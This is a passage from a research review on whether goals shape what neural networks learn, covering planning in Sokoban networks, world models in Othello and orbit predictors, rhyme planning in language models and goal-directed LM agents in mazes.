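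*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the right move and then drops it. The paper argues that learned preferences about moves override the look-ahead. The network therefore seems to combine some search with learned values. It can work out something that would help it win but not act on it, which a strong version of the use claim would rule out.

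### A network with no built-in planner

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player must push four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level impossible to finish.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network that most of this work studies. Its three layers process the board three times before each move, in rounds called ticks, and the network retains some of its activity from one move to the next. It receives 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate world model or search procedure. However, its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it applies the same calculations at every square, so its design favours knowledge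 organised by location.

Guez and colleagues noticed that the network solved more levels if it had extra time before its first move. This suggested planning, but complicated stored responses might also produce the same effect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a network of this kind. For every square, they trained one probe to predict which direction the player would next step onto it from, and another to predict which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

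Both probes did far better with the network's activity than similar probes did with the picture of the board, so they weren't just solving the puzzle themselves. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the predictions became more accurate over those ticks, so the network was improving its plan before it moved.

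The network sometimes dropped a plan. In one level, it first planned to move a box along the shortest route, down a corridor. A box there would have blocked the player's way to another box and its target, and the network replaced the route with a longer one. It also adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern of activity that their probe classified as "never" to the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for a step or push along that route. They counted the edit as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

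| What the edit changed | Success, by layer edited | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 95%, 90% and 99% | 34%, 30% and 28% |
| A box's route | 56%, 73% and 81% | 32%, 31% and 4% |

Results with random patterns varied widely, but the difference is large, and damage alone would rarely make the network finish a level by the long route.

### Time to think

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network for two billion steps. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Giving the network six extra computation steps at the start of each level raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

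The extra time mainly stops the network from being greedy. In levels that it could solve only with the extra time, it had been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time made about 7% of levels solvable, but it also caused the network to fail about 2% that it had solved before.

The network also learned to give itself this time. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step loses 0.1 points. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new networks with a slightly smaller penalty for standing still, standing still replaced much of the circling.

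This is a learned version of the trade-off in Russell and Wefald's theory. Four steps of pacing lose the player 0.4 points and finishing earns 10, so, ignoring the smaller rewards, pacing to think longer is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. The network doesn't appear to calculate this. A probe for whether the player was pacing did poorly, so pacing may be a habit that training rewarded.

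### How a plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network builds its plans. The network stores paths in 59 of its 96 channels. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right.

The small board below shows the idea. It has walls along its bottom and right edges, and the player can reach the squares above the box and those to the left of column a.

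| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall |
| **3** | floor | floor | target |

1. The network starts paths at both ends. The box activates "push down" and "push right" at a1. The target activates "push right" at b3, because a push from there would put a box on the target.
2. It extends these paths in both directions. "Push down" at a1 activates "push down" at a2, where the box would be after the first push. Working backwards from the target, "push right" at b3 activates "push right" at a3. Meanwhile the other path from the box spreads to b1 and c1.
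3. When a path can't go straight on, it turns. A box at a3 can't go further down because of the wall, so "push down" at a2 activates "push right" at a3. The path from the box has now met the path from the target.
4. Walls produce negative values. The path along the top row reaches c1 and can't continue right or down. The negative values spread back along it through the same connections that built it, and weaken "push right" at b1 and then at a1.
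5. The directions compete at each square. "Push down" at a1 is now stronger than "push right", and it suppresses it.

The plan is to push the box down twice and then right twice. Other channels turn this plan into moves for the player, who must first stand above the box. After each push, the network receives the new position and deletes the step it has just carried out.

The connections that extend a path, called kernels, encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The network learned this fact because it helped to earn reward, without being given a model containing it or being trained to predict the next position. The network also has separate channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, so that two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

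Several experiments support this account. Wiping the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only because there are more path channels. When the researchers changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, the network planned a path through the wall.

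The account also explains why the network fails on some larger boards. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on larger ones its paths fade before they meet. Unmodified, it solved a certain zigzag level only up to 15 by 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues added 20% to the strength of the connections that maintain and extend paths, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. The success of this repair is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

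They found similar channels and connections in four more separately trained networks of the same design. Other designs may work differently. A network with no memory between moves also represented a long-term plan, but it had to work the plan out afresh at every move and couldn't use extra thinking steps to improve it. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of the game Pac-Man. By October 2026, other researchers were treating the findings as a benchmark. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns them into a checklist that includes improving plans gradually, searching from both ends and extending several plans at once. The checklist is a sign that other researchers accept the findings, but it isn't new evidence about the network.

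### Where the goal is

Taufeeque and colleagues changed their minds about whether this counts as search. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the one with the highest value. They had looked for a number representing each plan's value and hadn't found one. By 2025 they thought the path channels themselves represent this value, since a stronger activation at a square makes the network more likely to choose the corresponding push. They now describe the network as an example of mesa-optimisation.

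There is good evidence that the network searches. It extends several routes, predicts where each push would put a box, drops routes that fail and chooses between the rest. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser also requires an explicitly represented objective, for which the evidence is much weaker.

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because paths grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one joins up first. Although training takes away 0.1 points per step, the network doesn't seem to store a penalty for length that a researcher could change. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both paths built to within two squares of the target, it chose the longer route. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

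The network represents the positions of the targets, and eight of its channels mainly track targets, boxes or the player. It can therefore plan for targets in new places without relearning how boxes move. But it plans to push boxes to targets because its connections begin a path at every target. Researchers have found no separate part that represents the task, so they would probably have to change those connections to make the network push boxes into corners instead.

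The network also does not seem to keep its next target as a separate instruction. In the 2024 experiments, a probe for the target that would next receive a box was only moderately accurate, scoring 54% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Editing the activity that the probe read had the intended effect less than 5% of the time, compared with 49% for the same kind of edit to the direction of a box.

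The network still behaves as though something keeps it from following bad plans. Edits to a box's direction mostly failed when they would have got the box stuck. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually made a better one. We would expect this if the plan depends on a goal stored elsewhere, such as in the network's connections. But the edits changed only one square, so the rest of the old plan may have contradicted them, which Taufeeque and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

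On some levels, the network also fails to take the whole task into account. In one, it pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, and repeats this indefinitely. A system that compared complete plans by how many boxes they left on targets should detect that this makes no progress. Such failures are rare, but they suggest that the goal is spread over many local rules, which usually work together.

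So the network has a general way of planning routes for boxes, but its goal is mostly built into that planning process. The goal is the same in every level, which makes it a standing goal, though a very narrow one. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 work, describes finding and modifying such a network's goals as a longer-term aim. Researchers have redirected a box along another route to the same target, which is a much smaller change.

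The evidence on the encoding claim is mixed. The rule that a push moves a box one square would be just as useful if the goal were to push boxes into corners, so this knowledge is fairly goal-neutral, even though the network learned it entirely from reward. The path channels are less neutral because they combine facts about the board with the network's goal. A low value at a square can mean either that a push is impossible or that it isn't useful.

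Sokoban can't show whether a goal makes a network ignore things, because nearly everything on the board matters. Moving a wall, box or target can change the solution. A better test would add details that never affect the reward, such as floor patterns, and compare a network trained to play the game with one trained to predict the whole picture. MuZero needs the same comparison. If only the prediction network kept track of the patterns, that would be good evidence that the goal had determined what the game-playing network stored.

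## What language models learn from prediction alone

A network trained only to predict is not trained to achieve a goal in the world that produced its data. Its knowledge might follow the structure of that world, or contain only the distinctions that its training task requires. The clearest tests use small artificial worlds, because researchers know exactly what there was to learn.

### Othello from a list of moves

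In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves. They gave it 20 million games of random legal moves, but no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained a second copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

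A probe could read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also edited the activity to change the disc that the probe read on one square. The model's predictions then nearly always matched the legal moves on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the edits had changed nothing. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

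This probe was a small nonlinear network, so it might have computed the board state itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler, linear probe works if it classifies squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that predicts as much of the board as possible without computing which discs have changed colour. It concludes that the evidence for a world model is strongest in this "mine" and "yours" form.

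That form suits the training task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, so one rule in terms of "mine" and "yours" covers both players. The model therefore encodes a real feature of its world, but in the form most convenient for predicting moves.

Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 championship games and edited one square at a time to see which squares affected each prediction. In the model trained on random games, mostly the squares that made a move legal affected its prediction. In the championship version, many other squares did too, because experts consider the whole board. Both models only predicted moves, but the experts had been trying to win, so people's goals can influence which facts a predictor uses even if it doesn't share those goals.

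The result holds in more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the models learned very similar features of the board.

A test in chess was less favourable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and had a program play against them, using legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made illegal moves. One model, trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games, played illegally in 97% of games against the most effective strategy. This is compatible with high accuracy on single moves. A model that picks a legal move 99% of the time will play at least one illegal move in about 40% of games in which it makes 50 moves.

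Balogh and Jelasity also had the program choose moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model used the board that the probe read, it should have made many illegal moves. It made illegal moves in 54% of games, compared with 67% when the program moved at random. They conclude that the boards their probes read play no causal role in most of the models. But the probes read only the last layer, and a model could use a representation of the board in earlier layers.

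### Do different models learn the same things?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even when their designs, tasks and kinds of data differ. The proposed reason is that they all approximate the statistical structure of the same world. If this is right, the training task has less influence on how a model represents its knowledge as the model improves.

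Suppose a researcher shows 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, she lists the ten others closest to it inside the image model, then lists the ten captions closest to its caption inside the language model. If the models had nothing in common, the two lists would share about 0.1 items on average. A much larger overlap would mean that both models treat the same things as similar.

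Such scores can rise even when models have not become more alike. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper models will tend to be higher by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for this and for network width. Items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another, but there was little evidence that the overall arrangement of items was converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that even the distances between neighbours did not match across models.

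The overall arrangement is still in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues replied that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can remove the evidence for convergence.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were similar mostly in the layers that process the input, and most similar on hard problems where their reasoning failed. On one measure of similarity, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike. The size of this difference is uncertain, because Gröger and colleagues found that the same measure can give inflated scores. The paper compares the models to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species, while the systems that use vision for planning and decisions differ greatly.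 If the comparison holds, goals affect how a system uses its knowledge more than how it encodes what it perceives.

Even clear convergence would not show that the world caused it, because models also share designs and learn from similar data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that matching patterns may be spurious, and recommends studying what representations do in the system as a whole. Still, models with different training tasks agree about neighbours, which is modest evidence for goal-neutral knowledge.

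### Predicting orbits without gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a force that also accounts for many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

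They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It was extremely accurate on new systems, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

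The model's predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all wrong, and three didn't include distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to predictions from a simple predictor that used the true masses and positions.

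Vafa and colleagues gave the model two correct force values from each test system, after which only the distance varied, so it did not have to infer the planet's mass from positions. Requiring that might have been unfair, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

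So the model learned to predict positions without learning the law that had produced them. The failure isn't inevitable. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) studies how the assumptions built into a transformer affect which world model it learns.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect in Othello. They took models that could predict legal moves and trained them further to draw the board. When a model drew the wrong board, that board often had the same legal moves as the right one. They also gave random yes-or-no labels to boards and checked how models extended the labels to other boards. On a scale where 1 means telling different boards apart perfectly, a transformer scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same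 legal moves.

This is a state abstraction. The Othello model can partly ignore differences that don't affect the next legal move, just as the door robot could ignore the lamp. But the model has no goal, so a training task can narrow what a system stores even without one.

The knowledge was still useful for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested the transformer on three new questions about the board and compared it with a network of the same design that had never learned to predict moves.

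| New question | Accuracy without move prediction | Accuracy after move prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

None of these questions is about legal moves, so the model must have learned a good deal about the board that it could use for other purposes.

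In a much smaller test, three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the correct force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of their answers were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in their training data, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have learned the law but failed to identify that it applied. They are also more than a year old.

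### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between knowing and using. They argue that networks, unlike the rats in the maze, usually fail to learn information that is irrelevant to the present task in a form they can use later. In their example, a model that has learned that Plato taught Aristotle can answer "Who did Plato teach?", but it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" only if the original sentence is in its context.

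In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code to each of 40 symbols. The model saw every codebook's full definition and practised encoding messages. In some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an exercise. The model could recite the codes for those symbols and could use them when the definition was in the prompt, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode the symbols from memory.

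In another experiment, the model learned facts about 1,000 invented things, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". It also saw nearly all of these facts in reverse ("fep are meeker than dax"), so it had thousands of examples of how reversal works. It still scored close to zero on the 200 facts whose reverse it hadn't seen.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents in mazes containing 20 objects each. In each maze, five of the objects were never used as targets in training. The agents passed these five many times, and they were trained partly to reconstruct what they saw. Yet they were much worse at finding these objects than the 15 usual targets.

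The codebook model could recite the missing codes, so it must have stored them, but in a form it couldn't use for encoding. The training task had therefore affected how its knowledge was organised. This is some of the best evidence for a version of the encoding claim that replaces goals with the training task.

The limitation mostly disappears when the information is in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model relevant documents from its training, mixed with irrelevant ones. It did very well on codes and reversals, but improved less in the mazes. The model also needed practice using information from the prompt. Without that practice, it scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codes, even with the right document. The researchers chose the documents, whereas a real system would have to find the relevant ones itself.

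Large language models may be less affected by this, because their training text often states the same fact in several ways. Related facts can also help. In a more natural dataset, where similar things had similar properties, even the model without retrieved documents handled reversals fairly well. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which language models combined facts from separate documents, though success rates were usually low.

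### The argument for rewards from the start

In *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) blame such weaknesses on next-word prediction itself. A model that sees "5 + 3 = 8" can reduce its errors by learning that an equals sign usually follows the second number, without learning to add. They argue that this ties a model's reasoning to the forms in which knowledge appeared in its training data, and that later reinforcement learning may not fix this. They propose using rewards to teach models to reason from the start, beginning with artificial tasks that use few symbols, because random combinations of words almost never solve a problem.

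Researchers tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and Befunge arranges its instructions on a grid. The prompts included each language's full rules and worked examples. Average accuracy was 12% in Brainf\*\*k and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples, most models could print two-letter words in Befunge more than 90% of the time, but none could write a factorial program, and the best succeeded on Fibonacci numbers 2% of the time. The best model in Brainf\*\*k was o1, which had been trained with extensive reinforcement learning. It printed two-letter words 65.5% of the time but sorted five items 1% of the time.

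These results show that the models of 2024 could not reliably apply familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar notation. The newest model tested was o1, so the scores don't show what models can do in October 2026. And o1's lead suggests that reinforcement learning helps even when it comes after training on prediction.

Han and colleagues' other experiments have a similar problem. In Go on a small board, a network that learned only from rewards won every game against one that only imitated expert games. It also won 66% of games against a network that had imitated experts and then learned from rewards, and 92% when a stronger penalty kept that network closer to the play it had learned by imitation. But they accept that without the penalty, and with enough training, learning from rewards can reach the same strategy with or without imitation first.

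They also trained a language model to find vectors at right angles to a given one. Its accuracy on test questions began at 89%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93%. When the model was trained on questions with bare answers before reinforcement learning, it ended at 80%. This is a good reason to avoid training on bare answers, but it doesn't show that next-word prediction is harmful, because the model that reached 93% had also begun by predicting text.

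Their proposal also gives little support to the encoding claim. They want a small reasoning network that looks things up in a separate store of knowledge, so it can apply the same reasoning to any subject. Rewards would teach the system how to reason and what to look up, but the store would need to be as neutral as possible between tasks.

### Is predicting the next word a goal?

The models in these experiments learned about boards, orbits and codes by prediction, and some of what they learned was useful for tasks they hadn't trained on. If large language models are general enough to qualify as general intelligences, this is evidence that the encoding claim doesn't hold for all of them. But the training task influenced which boards the Othello models confused and whether the codebook model could use the codes it had stored, so these results don't show that the models' knowledge simply mirrors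 the world.

During this kind of training the text is already fixed, so the model's guesses can't bring anything about. Sutton denies that prediction is a goal for the same reason. This counts against a reply that a defender of the encoding claim could make, that next-word prediction is the model's goal and has organised its knowledge.

A system whose goal was to predict accurately would have a reason to repeat one letter forever when writing its own text, because the next letter would then be easy to predict. Training on fixed text never rewards a model for making text easier to predict, so it does not encourage this goal. A model that continues a detective story by introducing an unexpected witness makes its next words harder to predict, but it is still doing what it was trained to do.

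If we broadened "goal" to include any measure by which a system improves, the encoding claim would be nearly empty, because every system that learns has such a measure. The claim would also no longer distinguish Sutton's view from the view that knowledge is organised by what predicts well.

Predicting text requires knowledge of people's goals. When a character in a story is late for a train, a model will predict her next action better if it represents her goal of catching the train. That goal is then part of the model's knowledge of the story, but the model can represent it without pursuing it.

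## Goals and plans in language models that act

A language model can represent a character's goal without pursuing it, but people can also give it a goal to pursue, such as repairing a program or finding the way through a maze. Researchers have some good evidence about how models pursue the goals they are given. Most of the evidence about standing goals, which would last from one task to the next, can be interpreted in more than one way.

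### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, pursues a goal given in its prompt. They gave the model a grid as text, with one token for each cell, and asked it to reach a goal cell one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells on each side and ranged from open floors to dense mazes.

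The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in the densest mazes were mistakes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the model was not just heading for a particular corner, as the cheese-seeking mouse often did.

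Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could handle a subgoal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, although it could see the whole grid and had no use for a key. In other grids, the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The model collected it in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs and in 75.5% of runs in the same grids without the key, a difference of about four runs in 100 that could easily be chance.

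The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data that keys matter in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. That is plausible but untested. If they are right, the model has a tendency that comes from training rather than the prompt. It looks more like one of shard theory's drives than a standing goal, because seeing a key triggers it and nothing suggests that the model would look for keys elsewhere.

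The model did much worse when fog hid the parts of the grid that it hadn't been near. It revisited the same ground, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning effort didn't help, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far more capable model, made most of the same mistakes. Both models focused on the next step and hardly ever reasoned about what they had already done. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* also reports uneven results for four other models in text mazes. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 80 to 86% accuracy on mazes of up to 7 by 7 cells when it reasoned step by step and the text stated which cells were next to each other. Newer models may well do better.

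### What the model's internal map explains

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished. They trained probes to predict what a cell contained from this activity and the cell's coordinates. Using the activity from before reasoning, a small nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells. On 11-by-11 grids it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

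The probe was better at finding the goal and the model's own position than at finding walls. Depending on the size of the grid, it identified 83 to 99% of goal squares, but it often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the right cell, even on the largest grids. Some of the mislabelling may come from how the probe was trained. A 15-by-15 grid has one goal square among 225 cells, but the researchers balanced the training data to include as many goal squares as open ones, which biases the probe towards labelling cells as goals.

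The map is vague about walls, even though they determine the route. The prompt lists every wall, and the model can look back at it whenever needed, so there is little need to copy all of them into the model's activity at one point in the text.

The researchers then tested whether the model's wrong moves were right on its own map. Suppose the goal is one row up, but the model's map puts it one row down. Stepping down would be a mistake in the real grid but a good move on the map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map that the probe read. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

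This is a sensible way to separate a model's beliefs from its goal, but the figure is hard to interpret. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so even a map with random errors would make some mistakes look reasonable. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% on the map. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell, and the fit improved when they allowed up to ten candidate cells. But with ten candidates, far more moves count as good.

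After reasoning, the map decoded from the model's activity was less accurate, falling from 75% to 60%, but the next move was easier to predict. A second probe, which predicted ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time from the activity before reasoning and 66.5% from the activity after it. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. A bigger probe did no better overall, so the probe probably wasn't working out the route itself.

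Routes often run straight for several cells, so a probe that could read only the general direction of the goal, and predicted that direction five times, would easily beat random guessing. The activity therefore contains the next move and perhaps a rough plan, but the result is much weaker than the one for the Sokoban network, whose plans researchers could edit.

Arghal and colleagues did try editing, using activation patching with grids in which they had moved the goal or the model's own position. Patching single layers at the points where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. The first edit practically gives the model a different grid and the second a different decision, so neither shows that the map the probe found guides the model's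 choices.

The study therefore supports the view that the model pursues its given goal and has rough information about where the goal is. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information in the form the probes read. It also doesn't show whether anything in the model represents the instruction to reach the goal, because the edits changed only where things were. And since a run ended when the model reached the goal square, the study provides no evidence about standing goals.

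### Keeping what the task needs

The shift from the map to the next move resembles a change from one state abstraction to another. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) directly tested which kind of abstraction a model keeps. Their model receives a description of the current and desired arrangements of objects in a row of containers. It can move left or right along the row, pick objects up and put them down.

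Suppose a model has to move a hat from the box to the left into a crate at the far end, while a coin, a spoon and a lamp stay where they are. A complete description records where all four objects are now and where they should end up, so the model could use it to predict what would happen if it moved the spoon. A description that preserves only the best action is just "hat, left". An intermediate description preserves the value of every action, and includes what the model is holding, what is nearby and which containers it still has to visit.

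Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, completed 3% of these tasks when it learned from examples in the prompt, and 88% after further training on the task. Mistral completed 2% and 92%. Li, Cao and Cheung trained probes for each fact in each kind of description, and scaled the results so that guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. The models that could do the task tended to keep facts such as which object to handle next, and to lose the complete arrangement. Phi-3, which could do some of the tasks without further training, showed the same tendency. Models that failed at the task kept none of the descriptions well.

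This evidence fits the use claim better than the encoding claim. The probes read the activity from which the model chooses its next action, and that activity lasts only for the current task. The model's connections may still store the fact that spoons stay where people put them, and the model could use the description in the prompt to answer a question about the spoon. The experiment shows that a given goal determines which facts the model's activity represents when it acts. The further training is closer to a case of encoding, because it changed the model's connections. To test whether it is one, researchers would have to check whether a model trained on this task gets worse at answering questions about spoons.

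Li, Cao and Cheung also question what the board representation inside Othello-GPT shows. Someone who knows all the legal moves in a position can work out most of the board, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would look much like one that had learned the board regardless of whether it helped prediction. This is consistent with the later finding that such networks confuse different boards that have the same legal moves.

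Developers can also have an agent keep its notes outside the network. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn an agent's observations into a short list of variables and discard the observations. When the task is to find an object in a house and put it somewhere, the variables include where the agent has searched, what it is carrying and which stage it has reached. For a science task that involves classifying things, the program keeps a small model of what exists and where it is. Hiding seven of the eight groups of variables significantly lowered agents' success rates, by up to 36.1 percentage points. These notes fit the encoding claim closely, since they differ from task to task. But the language model that reads them uses the same general knowledge for every task.

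### Choosing the rhyme first

A goal can also be as small as the last word of a line. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, its activity already contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit".

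When the researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the first version even before the last word. When they added a pattern for "green", the model could end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The pattern therefore influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, as we expect a plan to do.

Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it. They tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For example, they changed a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain" by averaging the model's activity at the end of lines that end in each of those sounds, subtracting the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and adding 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Most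 models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they rhymed at all without the change.

The words in the middle of the line changed too. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to finish the second line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. The method also worked for short answers, where a model that is about to say "elephant" has to choose "an" first.

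Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal. But Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that most models may not carry a plan. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break in models from all three families they tested, but patching the activity there changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In that model, the information moves from the rhyming word to the line break about 30 layers in, and five small components carry about 90% of it. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

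The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a plan. Suppose one courier memorises an address and another checks the envelope at every junction. Both reach the right house, and changing the address on the envelope before they set off would redirect both, but only the first remembers the destination. Maar and colleagues often steered the model at the last word of the first line, which is like changing the address on the envelope. Their results show that the rhyme influences the middle of the second line, while Ma and Rui's show that few models store the rhyme separately in advance.

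Some small models may not do even that much. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the line about the carrot, and the model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the words before it. The paper's working explanation is that the model improvised, and that the sound and subject of the poem combined only at the end.

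Models trained only to predict text also showed signs of planning in Maar and colleagues' tests. This is unsurprising, because poets choose words that lead up to their rhymes, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can predict the middle of the line better. The guess is only a forecast when the model reads a poem, but it can work as a target when the model writes one. A planned rhyme is therefore an example of how prediction can produce a small piece of goal-directed structure. It serves a given goal, the request for a couplet, and is no longer needed when the line ends.

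### Consistent preferences

One way to look for standing goals in models is to ask them to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

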